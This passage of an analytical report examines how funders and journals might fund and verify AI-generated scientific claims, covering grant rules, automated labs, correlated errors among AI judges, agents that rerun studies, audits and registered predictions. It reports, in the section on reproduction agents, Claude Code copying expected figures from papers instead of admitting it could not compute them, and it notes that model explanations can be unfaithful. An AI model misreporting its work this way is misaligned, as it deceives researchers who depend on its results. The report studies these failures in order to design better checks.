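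The cap affects few people. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) says that 1.3% of applicants in 2024 submitted more than six applications. Like arXiv's monthly limit, the cap mainly stops extreme cases, but it can also restrict scientists who have never used AI. University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* explains that resubmissions count toward the cap, as do applications withdrawn after peer review. Someone who co-leads several projects may therefore reach it quickly.

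The rule on AI is harder to apply, because "substantially" could mean almost anything from polishing a paragraph to generating the research plan. NIH can enforce it only by using detectors, which make mistakes, or by relying on applicants to be honest. Universities have started asking applicants for written assurance. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires investigators to certify that AI did not substantially develop any section of their application.

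Other large funders have focused more on the applicant's responsibility. In December 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) encouraged applicants to say whether and how they had used generative AI. The European Research Council said the same month that applicants who use AI remain fully responsible for what they submit. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder, took a similar position in 2024. None of the three refused applications just because AI had helped develop them.

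Funders have been stricter with referees. NIH prohibits them from using AI for their critiques, and UKRI's 2024 policy banned assessors from using generative AI. NSF told its referees not to upload any part of a proposal to a tool it had not approved. The main reason is confidentiality, since a referee who pastes a proposal into a public chatbot gives someone's unpublished idea to a company. This argument is weaker against a model that the agency runs on its own computers. Google DeepMind, which develops AI models, wants funders to let referees use them for objective tasks such as finding errors.

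It is unclear whether these rules improve the choice of projects. *The AI Grant Writing Paradox*, a blog post by Granted AI, which sells grant-writing software, says that AI-assisted proposals to NIH succeed more often but are less innovative. The company has an interest in saying that AI wins grants, and scientists who use AI may differ from other applicants in other ways. If the pattern is real, referees are rewarding polished and familiar proposals, and they could keep doing so even if applicants wrote every word themselves.

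Britain's Medical Research Council, part of UKRI, has gone back to interviewing shortlisted applicants. An interview tests whether applicants understand their own proposal, which matters more than who drafted it. But interviews take time, and Google DeepMind warns that relying less on the written proposal could favour established scientists.

### Can an honest applicant get an AI-generated idea tested?

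Suppose a liver specialist asks Co-Scientist for drug targets, likes one of its suggestions and applies to NIH for money to test it in mice. The specialist designs the experiments, writes the whole application and says where the hypothesis came from. NIH's rule could be read as allowing the application, because AI did not develop it. The rule could also be read as excluding it, because the central idea is not the applicant's own and the rule exists to ensure that ideas are original.

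On the stricter reading, the specialist would be better off not mentioning Co-Scientist's role. NIH would then fund tests of AI-originated claims only when applicants hid the claims' origin, and the record of that origin would be wrong from the start. The agency could avoid this by stating that applicants may propose to test an AI-generated hypothesis if they disclose that AI generated it and take responsibility for the research plan. It could still reject the scientist who submits 40 generated applications.

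The ambiguity is awkward because other parts of the US government are paying for AI systems to generate hypotheses.

### Paying for automated laboratories

Google DeepMind argues that funders should respond to the growing supply of ideas by opening up existing laboratories and building automated ones. Many scientists already struggle to get time in the facilities they need. NSF is putting $100 million into a national network of automated laboratories, which it calls programmable cloud laboratories. Researchers anywhere in the country would send instructions over the internet and get measurements back after robots ran the experiment. NSF chooses the laboratories through a competition.

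President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. It puts the Department of Energy in charge of connecting the government's supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. The order also requires the department to review which federal laboratories could run experiments directed by AI. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million in initial investments, including robotics as well as models and data. Google DeepMind calls the mission a promising way to give researchers access to AI agents, and says the mission will open the national laboratories' experimental facilities to universities and AI companies.

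The Department of Energy was also the main funder of the A-Lab, where robots made samples much faster than anyone could reliably identify them. A new automated laboratory could easily repeat that mistake if its budget covers robots but not chemists to interpret the results.

Britain already has the £81 million Materials Innovation Factory in Liverpool, and the government has asked for ideas for further automated laboratories. The government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk research, invited proposals for an "AI scientist" that could form a hypothesis, run the experiment and interpret the result. It chose 12 of the 245 applications and gave each about £500,000 for nine months' work. That is long enough to test whether a system can complete an experiment, but probably too short for another laboratory to replicate its findings.

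Google DeepMind has built a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London. It also gives independent scientists grants and access to Co-Scientist to test hypotheses from its agents. The company does not say how large these grants are or how it selects recipients. Outside tests are more convincing than a developer's own, but if the company chooses who tests its product, and perhaps which hypotheses they test, the results can still make the product look better than it is. Publishing every result, including the failures, would largely solve this problem.

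### Paying for proofs and proof checking

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has a programme called expMath that aims to develop an AI "co-author" for mathematicians. It funds systems that break a problem into smaller lemmas, which helps to find proofs, and systems that translate between ordinary mathematical prose and formal proof, which helps to check them.

The AI for Math Fund supports a similar mixture. According to UCLA, the fund has announced $18 million in grants, with up to $1 million for each of its first 29 projects. One UCLA project is developing proof-search algorithms and will test them on Sidorenko's conjecture, an open problem about networks. Georgia Tech's *Anton Leykin Awarded AI for Math Fund Grant* describes a project more useful for validation, which will connect Lean to Macaulay2, a program that many mathematicians use for algebraic calculations. Mathematicians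 will then be able to formalize proofs that rely on those calculations. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund*, the fund also offers seed grants of up to $100,000 for early prototypes, datasets, software and workshops, and considers applications as they arrive.

NSF has founded an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University. CPS-VO's *New NSF-Funded Institute at Carnegie Mellon to Advance AI-Driven Mathematical Discovery* describes it as a three-year pilot also supported by the Simons Foundation, a private charity that funds mathematics and basic science. Within weeks of its launch, the institute was helping to run a workshop where mathematicians spent a week writing material on partial differential equations in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, according to *The NSF Mathematics Institutes* (Roberts, 2026).

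The Navier–Stokes equations belong to this family, and OpenAI announced its proof about them eleven months later. Paying people to write formal definitions in advance is cheap, and nobody can suspect them of fitting a definition to a proof that does not exist yet.

### Generating claims and checking them

It would be useful to know how much funders spend on producing claims and how much on finding out whether they are true. The headline figures don't say, because most of the programmes pay for both:

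| Programme | Announced size | How it could produce claims | How it could check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's automated laboratories | $100 million | AI agents use them to search for new results | Researchers use them to test or repeat earlier results |
| ARIA's AI scientists | About £6 million | The systems propose hypotheses | The systems run experiments on their own hypotheses |
| AI for Math Fund | $18 million | Proof-search algorithms | Tools for formal proof |
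| Simons programme for mathematicians | $15 million | Researchers get access to AI models | Workshops and conferences on AI-generated results |

A few budgets are dedicated to replication, and they are small. In 2016 the Dutch Research Council set aside €3 million over three years for repeating important studies. DARPA funded SCORE, a large programme on the credibility of social and behavioural science, with an initial award of about $7.6 million to the Center for Open Science. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology spent about $2 million over eight years and repeated 50 experiments from 23 papers, or roughly $40,000 per experiment. At that rate, the money for NSF's network would pay for repeating about 2,500 experiments.

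These figures understate total spending on replication, because laboratories often use ordinary grants to repeat a published experiment before building on it. The figures are also a poor guide to future costs. The cancer project spent much of its time getting materials and missing details from the original authors. If an automated laboratory publishes the exact instructions for an experiment, a second laboratory in the network could repeat it within days. That would expose a contaminated sample or a faulty instrument at the first site, though a mistake in the shared instructions would affect both.

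Whether the new laboratories help with validation therefore depends on who uses them. If AI agents looking for new materials use all the laboratory time, the number of untested claims may grow faster than before. A funder could prevent this by reserving a fixed share of that time for repeating other people's results.

People's time needs funding too. In November 2026 the Simons Foundation announced more than 120 early-career posts in AI-enabled science, averaging at most about $580,000 each (*New $70M Philanthropic Effort Creates 120 Research Positions Across New York*, 2026). The new researchers may check some AI-generated claims, but the stated aim is discovery, so they will probably add to the number that need checking.

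### The Simons programme and its independence

On 15 October 2026, nine days after OpenAI released its 722 papers, the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians adapt to AI. The advisory group AGMAI had recently asked laboratories to pay for the work of understanding their results. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that the programme will support workshops, conferences and other activities where mathematicians can assess AI-assisted results and develop standards for reviewing them.

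Some of the $15 million is computing and model access rather than money. OpenAI is contributing $5 million and also offering its models and computing power. EconoTimes reports that the announcements did not specify Anthropic's share, but 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts it at $5 million, including computing and access to Claude. Providing access to its own model probably costs a company less than a customer would pay for it, and recipients cannot use that access to pay salaries.

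Even if the $15 million were all cash and went only to the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, it would come to about $40,000 per problem. That might pay a young mathematician for six months, which could be enough to understand one difficult proof but not to build a career on that work. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which summarises the views of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry, recommends that departments treat turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics as an important contribution when they hire and promote people.

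The programme's finances also create a conflict of interest. As Torres points out, the companies that supply the tools are helping to pay for the standards meant to govern them. This matters even if everyone acts in good faith, because a mathematician whose research depends on free computing from OpenAI has a reason not to annoy the company. Workshops may also come to focus on how to use the models well, rather than on whether laboratories should be testing unreleased models on famous problems at all.

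Some mathematicians object to the arrangement. *OpenAI försöker blidka arga matematiker* (Stenlund, 2026) presents the donation as an attempt to placate critics after the dispute over Navier–Stokes. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) quotes the Association for Human Mathematics as saying that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". On this view, OpenAI created the burden of checking the papers and is paying a small part of the cost. That may be true, but the papers will need checking whether or not OpenAI pays, so it is a reason to ask for more money with fewer conditions.

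The main safeguard is that the foundation, not the companies, runs the awards, through an open call for proposals. The foundation's president, David Spergel, has insisted that mathematicians lead the discussions. The foundation also has its own money and supported mathematics, including the development of Lean, long before this programme, so it depends much less on the companies than a new institute created by them would.

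AGMAI is more strictly independent. Its members accept no payment, and it publishes its recommendations and offers them to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics. This makes its advice easier to trust, but an unpaid group of nine cannot fund a summer school or pay a postdoctoral researcher to spend a year reading a proof. Mathematicians need outside money for that, and the Simons arrangement is a reasonable way to accept it from AI companies.

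The safeguards protect the choice of recipients better than they protect what recipients feel free to say. The foundation could reduce the pressure on recipients to hold back by paying for computing in cash, so that researchers could choose any company's model or an open one. It could also promise to continue a grant if a company withdrew its support. The programme is less than two months old, and its safeguards have not yet been seriously tested. A group with Simons funding may eventually want to recommend something that OpenAI and Anthropic strongly oppose, such as AGMAI's request about unreleased models. The safeguards will have worked if the group can publish that recommendation and still get its next grant.

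## What checking arrangements would admit true findings without lowering standards?

No funder could pay for people to check every AI-originated claim carefully, so journals and research communities must decide which checks to require and who should do them. A good arrangement would keep the proportion of accepted claims that are true from falling as more claims arrive, while rejecting few true ones. Both aims are necessary because a journal could avoid publishing false results by rejecting everything, or avoid missing true ones by accepting everything.

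### The same check with more claims

If the detection rate is the share of true claims that pass and the false-positive rate is the share of false claims that pass, then

positive predictive value = (share true × detection rate) ÷ (share true × detection rate + share false × false-positive rate)

Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, 10% of which are true, with an experiment that has a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Of the 100 true hypotheses, 80 pass, and so do 45 of the 900 false ones. Of the 125 that pass, 80 are true, which is a positive predictive value of 64%.

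An AI system then proposes 100,000 hypotheses, of which 1% are true. The same experiment now passes 800 true hypotheses and 4,950 false ones, so only 14% of the results that pass are true. That is ten times as many true findings as before, but 110 times as many false ones. The 1% is an illustration, because nobody knows the figure for most AI systems. A system that proposed better hypotheses than people do would instead raise the share of passing results that are true.

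| Arrangement for the 100,000 hypotheses | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, as before | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| One check with a false-positive rate of 0.45% | 800 | About 450 | 64% |
| Two independent checks, each as before | 640 | About 250 | 72% |
| Two checks, where the second repeats half of the first one's false positives | 640 | 2,475 | 21% |

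Making the first check stricter would require more data for all 100,000 hypotheses. In a standard two-sided statistical test, cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.45% without missing more true effects takes about 70% more data. If the laboratory instead added a second experiment, it would retest only the 5,750 hypotheses that passed the first. This takes much less extra data and gives a higher positive predictive value, but it loses another 160 true findings.

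The second experiment works this well only if it is independent of the first, meaning that a false claim that has passed the first check is no more likely than any other false claim to pass the second. If both laboratories use the same contaminated cells, many false claims will pass both checks. In the last row of the table, the second check is as good as the first when used alone, but it raises the positive predictive value only from 14% to 21%.

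### AI systems checking AI systems

The cheapest second check is to ask another AI model. Asking several adds less reliability than their number suggests, because models tend to make mistakes on the same items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. If the models had made their mistakes independently, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item in 1,000, but they were all wrong on 51.

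Kohli converts this overlap into an effective number of independent judges, k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost always have been right.

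Some of these mistakes may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, so the figures may not apply to scientific claims. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten other judges, which together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. It also found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

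A second model can still be useful. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) suggests that two different models may review papers better together than either does alone, though it considers current models unsuitable for scoring or screening papers. The risk is treating unanimous approval as proof. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which automated review accepted 10 of 45 manuscripts by AI research systems. Human referees reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews of those ten. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes measuring how often a panel's members accept the same false claims, and checking the riskiest approvals against evidence.

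### Agents that rerun a study

AI agents can provide some of that evidence by repeating a study's analysis. People have rarely had time to do this on a large scale. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) mentions a project in which 507 analysts spent several years reanalysing 100 studies.

AI agents do well at reproducing published results when they have working code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the data and code from 54 papers. Claude Code completed 93% of 221 tasks correctly, including every task for 78% of the papers. OpenAI's Codex completed 62% of the tasks, and every task for 36% of the papers. The researchers had already reproduced nearly all the results by hand, so these figures measure the agents' ability rather than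 the papers' reproducibility. A journal that rejected every paper Claude Code could not fully reproduce would have turned away more than a fifth of them by mistake.

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the data and a description of the methods, but not the code, for 48 papers that people had already reproduced. The three best agents still got the direction of the effects right 85% to 91% of the time. Most of the errors arose because the papers did not describe their methods fully, which a referee would want to know.

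Holtdirk and colleagues gave Claude the data and text of 180 studies. It reached the original conclusion in 80% of the studies where it produced a usable estimate, but came very close to the original effect size in only 24%. In a subset that people had also reanalysed, Claude reached the original conclusion 95% of the time, compared with 83% for the human reanalysts. This higher agreement could be a weakness, because Claude may have followed the papers too closely. Its estimates correlated at 0.46 with the published effects but only 0.11 with the human reanalysts' estimates. However, showing it only the abstract made little difference.

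Alizadeh and colleagues found a clearer case of this problem. Ten of their tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and Claude Code recognised all ten as impossible. When it was also given the published paper, its accuracy on these tasks fell to 63%, because it tended to copy the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that it could not calculate one. Ten tasks is a small sample, but Kohler and colleagues also saw agents copy results in early versions of their system. A journal should therefore hide the published results from an agent that reruns a study and use ordinary software to compare the numbers afterwards.

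Machine-learning papers are harder to reproduce. Salunkhe and colleagues tested whether four AI models could reproduce a chosen result from each of 100 papers. Where the code, data and trained model had been released, the most successful AI model reproduced the result for 41% of papers. Without the trained model, the highest rate was 27%. Without the code, it was 15%, achieved by a different AI model. Anyone can download three of the four AI models tested, and stronger commercial ones would probably do better. More computing time alone would not have helped much, because most failed runs stopped before using all the time they had.

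Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, organised a larger effort in the summer of 2026. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 conference papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. The second figure is weak evidence of widespread error, because there were about 16 claims per paper and some of the supposed refutations were wrong. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

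Agents can also look for mismatches between a paper and its code. Udell (2026), in *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, describes audits of 50 papers that took about 40 minutes each and produced 1,105 possible errors. One paper described a method as 2.5 times as fast as a rival, but its timings showed a factor of 1.32. Experts have not yet checked most of these findings. In other work that Udell cites, experts confirmed 83% of a sample of 316 reported errors, but the best model found only 39% of 713 errors that researchers had planted. It is therefore worth having referees check the errors that agents report, but a report that lists no errors is weak evidence that a paper is sound.

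A successful rerun cannot show that the data are genuine. It also provides no independent check on a false positive that arose by luck, because rerunning the analysis on the same data will produce the same number.

### Records and registered predictions

A provenance record that shows how many attempts were made can protect readers against lucky results, and logs and code also helped an AI auditor find hidden faults. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes judging such records by whether readers can trace each claim to its sources, whether the sources support it, whether the record shows conflicting evidence, and whether a person can check the claim faster than they could redo the work. The last criterion is the hardest to meet, because nobody could read a complete log of 10,000 agents working for 88 hours. A useful record therefore has to link each claim to the few steps it depends on.

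Even complete records have limits. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (2026) warns that links to evidence can be wrong and that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. The computing environment, not the model being checked, should therefore produce the log. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) applies a similar rule within an automated research system, where a separate component must judge each step by what the code did and ignore summaries. But an accurate record does not make up for a badly designed experiment.

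Researchers can also register a prediction publicly before collecting the data. They then cannot change the hypothesis to fit the result or quietly switch to a more favorable measure. Ding and colleagues list preregistration of AI-generated hypotheses as an open problem and want a shared record that would discourage selective reporting. Preregistration takes very little effort, but if a system registered 1,000 false predictions, about 50 would still pass, on average, a test with a false-positive rate of 5%. A registry would therefore have to show all of a system's predictions together, including those that failed or that nobody tested.

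### How physicists keep data back

Physicists have a stricter version of this safeguard. In a blind analysis, they use simulated data to settle their methods before looking at the real measurements. The VERaiPHY initiative is trying to extend such standards to machine learning. Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026) explain in *VERaiPHY* that the initiative grew out of PHYSTAT, a series of meetings on statistics in physics that began at CERN in 2000. At a meeting in 2024, participants repeatedly discussed how to connect new machine-learning methods with statistical tests. VERaiPHY consists of ten articles, mostly by early-career researchers, on topics such as uncertainty, robustness and claims of discovery.

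In *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, which draws the series together, Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) argue that how strict a check needs to be depends on where in the analysis a mistake would occur. If an algorithm keeps 60% of the interesting particle collisions when it could have kept 80%, physicists need more data, but the loss will not lead them to announce a false discovery as long as they account for it. A simulation that misrepresents the detector is more dangerous, because it can make ordinary collisions look like new physics.

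They also treat anything an AI system finds while exploring data as a suggestion, not yet a claim. Physicists should then test it on data not used in the search, or correct for the number of places the system looked. AI agents should tune an analysis only on simulations and leave the real data for the final test, so that they cannot adapt the method to chance patterns in those data.

This is a good model for other fields that can hold data back. It is harder to follow in cosmology, where there is only one universe to observe, and in fields without reliable simulations. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* also acknowledges that physics has nothing like Lean, and that checking an agent's analysis can become as hard as writing it. VERaiPHY mostly covers machine learning as a tool, with much less about agents that run whole studies. Experiments and journals would also still have to adopt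 its guidance.

### Random audits

Some checks take too many resources to run on every paper, but the possibility of being checked can still make authors more careful. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models a conference whose referees properly verify some papers and judge the rest quickly, by appearances. Suppose they can verify only 1,000 of 10,000 papers, and the errors in their quick judgements vary as much as the papers' true quality does. The correlation between a paper's score and its quality then falls from 1, its value when every paper is verified, to 0.74, and authors gain more from making their papers look good.

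You et al. want conferences to pick accepted papers at random, rerun the code or check a theorem, and publish the outcome alongside the paper. This proposal does not depend on their conclusion that the incentive to do careful work will collapse by default. That conclusion seems too pessimistic, since it assumes that checking capacity stays fixed while claims multiply, and agents that rerun code are already adding capacity.

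In *Association of Random Audits of Researchers With Improved Overall Quality of Research*, Barnett, Graves and Zardo simulated laboratories that succeed by publishing positive results. Without audits, the share of positive findings that were false rose to about two-thirds. Auditing 1.94% of publications prevented this runaway growth in 95% of simulations. The model is very simple, and its auditors knew which hypotheses were true, though adding errors of up to 20% made no difference. Barnett and colleagues put the cost at $169 per publication. If that is an average over all publications, each audit costs about $8,700, which looks high given their assumption that a scientist could review ten publications a month.

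Random audits suit AI-originated claims particularly well, because they fall mainly on whoever publishes most. If auditors examine 2% of papers, a company that publishes 100 has an 87% chance of having at least one audited, compared with 2% for someone who publishes a single paper. The auditors need the logs and data, so a journal would have to require authors to keep them.

Checks that take little effort, such as the *Lancet* audit's search for invented references, can be run on every paper instead of a sample. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the auditors used AI to distinguish fabrications from formatting differences such as abbreviated titles.

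### Replication before an expensive decision

Only new data can expose most results that arose by chance, but collecting it is costly. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology spent about $40,000 per experiment. At that rate, replicating all 5,750 results that passed in the example above would cost $230 million. A replication fund could get more for its money by waiting to test a claim until someone is about to make an expensive decision that depends on it.

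Suppose drug companies picked 100 of those results at random and ran a $10 million phase 2 trial based on each. About 14 of the results would be true. Replicating all 100 first would cost $4 million and leave about 11 true results and 4 false ones, so the companies would run 15 trials instead of 100. They would lose three true leads but save around $850 million. The calculation assumes that the replications are independent, and even a true result in cells may not help patients, but replicating first would still save money under much less favourable assumptions.

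Researchers also need a reason to do this work. In 2026, NeurIPS invited papers that reproduce published claims, including confirmations of earlier results and studies that use AI tools. *Position* (2025) calls for machine-learning conferences to create a track for refutations and critiques, because researchers can waste years building on a flawed paper that nobody has publicly challenged.

### Labels and repositories

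A repository could accept claims before they are replicated and label each with the checks it has passed so far, such as "code rerun on the original data" or "replicated by another laboratory". An unknown author could then publish a true result without persuading anyone to vouch for it, and readers would know how far to rely on it. You et al. suggest something similar for conferences, where a quick first stage would establish whether a paper's main claims come with code, data or proofs that someone could check. Only papers that passed would go on to a full review.

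Labels work best when they name a specific check. "Verified in Lean" is misleading if the code proves only a corollary. Researchers thought a known compound was new because the materials database marked it as "theoretical". Journalists and hurried readers may ignore a label, so it should appear in the title or citation. It should also change if a later check fails.

Trombetti mentions Palomar, a registry of Lean-verified results, and expects his own site, ProofForum, to complement it by helping people understand proofs. In *Designing a Scientific System Ready for AI Generated Papers*, Monperrus goes further and proposes a separate preprint server for AI-authored work. Each paper would name the model and the people who guided it, and algorithms would decide which papers deserved human attention.

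The requirement to name the model and the people is useful on any server. The algorithmic selection would be much riskier, because a blind spot shared by the models could hide the same true findings from everyone. A separate server might also give authors a reason to conceal their use of AI so they could publish on the ordinary one.

### Making submitters do more of the checking

Journals could shift some of the work of checking from referees to authors by requiring more before submission. You et al. suggest that authors name one main claim and attach a plan for verifying it. Journals could also require code that runs on a fresh computer, or a formal proof where that is practical.

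Such requirements would also lead authors to drop weak claims. If they discarded 90% of the false hypotheses in the earlier example and 10% of the true ones, the original experiment would pass 720 true hypotheses and 495 false ones. The positive predictive value would rise from 14% to 59%, even though their screening was less strict than the experiment. As with any second check, this works only if the screening and the experiment are not wrong about the same hypotheses.

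One objection is that poorer researchers could not afford the extra work, although the cost is often modest for computational studies. Salunkhe and colleagues limited each reproduction to the smallest experiment that would support the paper's main claim, and to 96 hours on a powerful graphics chip, which would cost at most $192 at their price of $2 an hour. That is still a lot for some researchers. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* offered the first 750 participants $20 each in computing credit, and every place was taken by 17 July, two weeks before the deadline.

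A fairer arrangement would have the journal run the same checks for everyone and charge only authors who submit more than a few papers a year. Udell thinks a journal could run audits for the price of one subscription to an AI service, plus computing costs that grow with the number of papers. Many journals in Udell's field forbid referees from giving confidential manuscripts to an AI tool, so the journal would need the authors' consent and a system that keeps their work private. Experimenters should not have to pay for a replication, because few university laboratories could afford to do every study twice.

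Another objection is that authors will learn to pass the tests. In a 2024 NeurIPS experiment cited by You et al., authors could satisfy an AI checklist assistant with invented justifications. Journals can make this harder by testing what the code does instead of what the authors say about it. They could publish the kinds of test they use, so that honest authors can prepare, but choose the data and random seeds after submission. Random audits help for the same reason, since authors can't prepare a paper for an inspection whose details they don't know.

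### Three kinds of claim

The right combination depends on what kind of evidence a claim needs:

| Kind of claim | What the submitter provides | What other people do | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Proof code, a short file with the statement, and a literature search | Run several checkers and read the statement and its definitions | The theorem is trivial or already known |
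| Computational | Code, data, logs and the attempt count | Rerun the study without seeing its results, then test it on new data | The old and new data share a bias |
| Experimental | A registered prediction, raw measurements and exact instructions | Test simpler explanations, and replicate before an expensive decision | Both laboratories make the same mistake, or the effect disappears in real use |

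The checking of formal claims can stay reliable under almost any increase in volume. If only one false claim in 100,000 got past the checkers and the people who read the statements, about 99.9% of accepted claims would be true even when 99% of submissions were false. A proof would then not need an established mathematician's endorsement to be accepted as correct, and an outsider's correct proof could be accepted as quickly as a professor's. Reading new definitions would become the bottleneck, as it already is for the classification of finite simple groups.

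Agents can do most of the routine checking of computational claims, with people examining the failures. Experimental claims still need the most human time. A robot can repeat a synthesis quickly, but the A-Lab's mistakes were in the interpretation of its samples, and rerunning the same analysis would have repeated them.

### Should AI claims face the same bar?

To give readers the same assurance, a claim needs stronger evidence if it came from a larger and less selective search. Applying the same test to every claim doesn't achieve this, as the fall from 64% to 14% shows. Some researchers will object that this is a double standard, because a claim is no less true when a machine proposed it, and stricter rules for AI-originated claims would punish authors who disclose their use of AI. That is a good argument for basing the requirement on the search and not asking for more evidence just because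 a model was involved.

The rule should therefore depend on how many attempts were made, whoever made them. Geneticists already work this way. When they search the whole genome for variants linked to a disease, they usually require a p-value below 5 in 100 million, because they are in effect running about a million tests. A scientist who uses AI to develop one well-argued hypothesis should face no extra requirements, but a human team that screens 100,000 compounds should. Authors would then have less reason to hide their use of AI and more reason to understate how many things they tried, so auditors should check the attempt count first.
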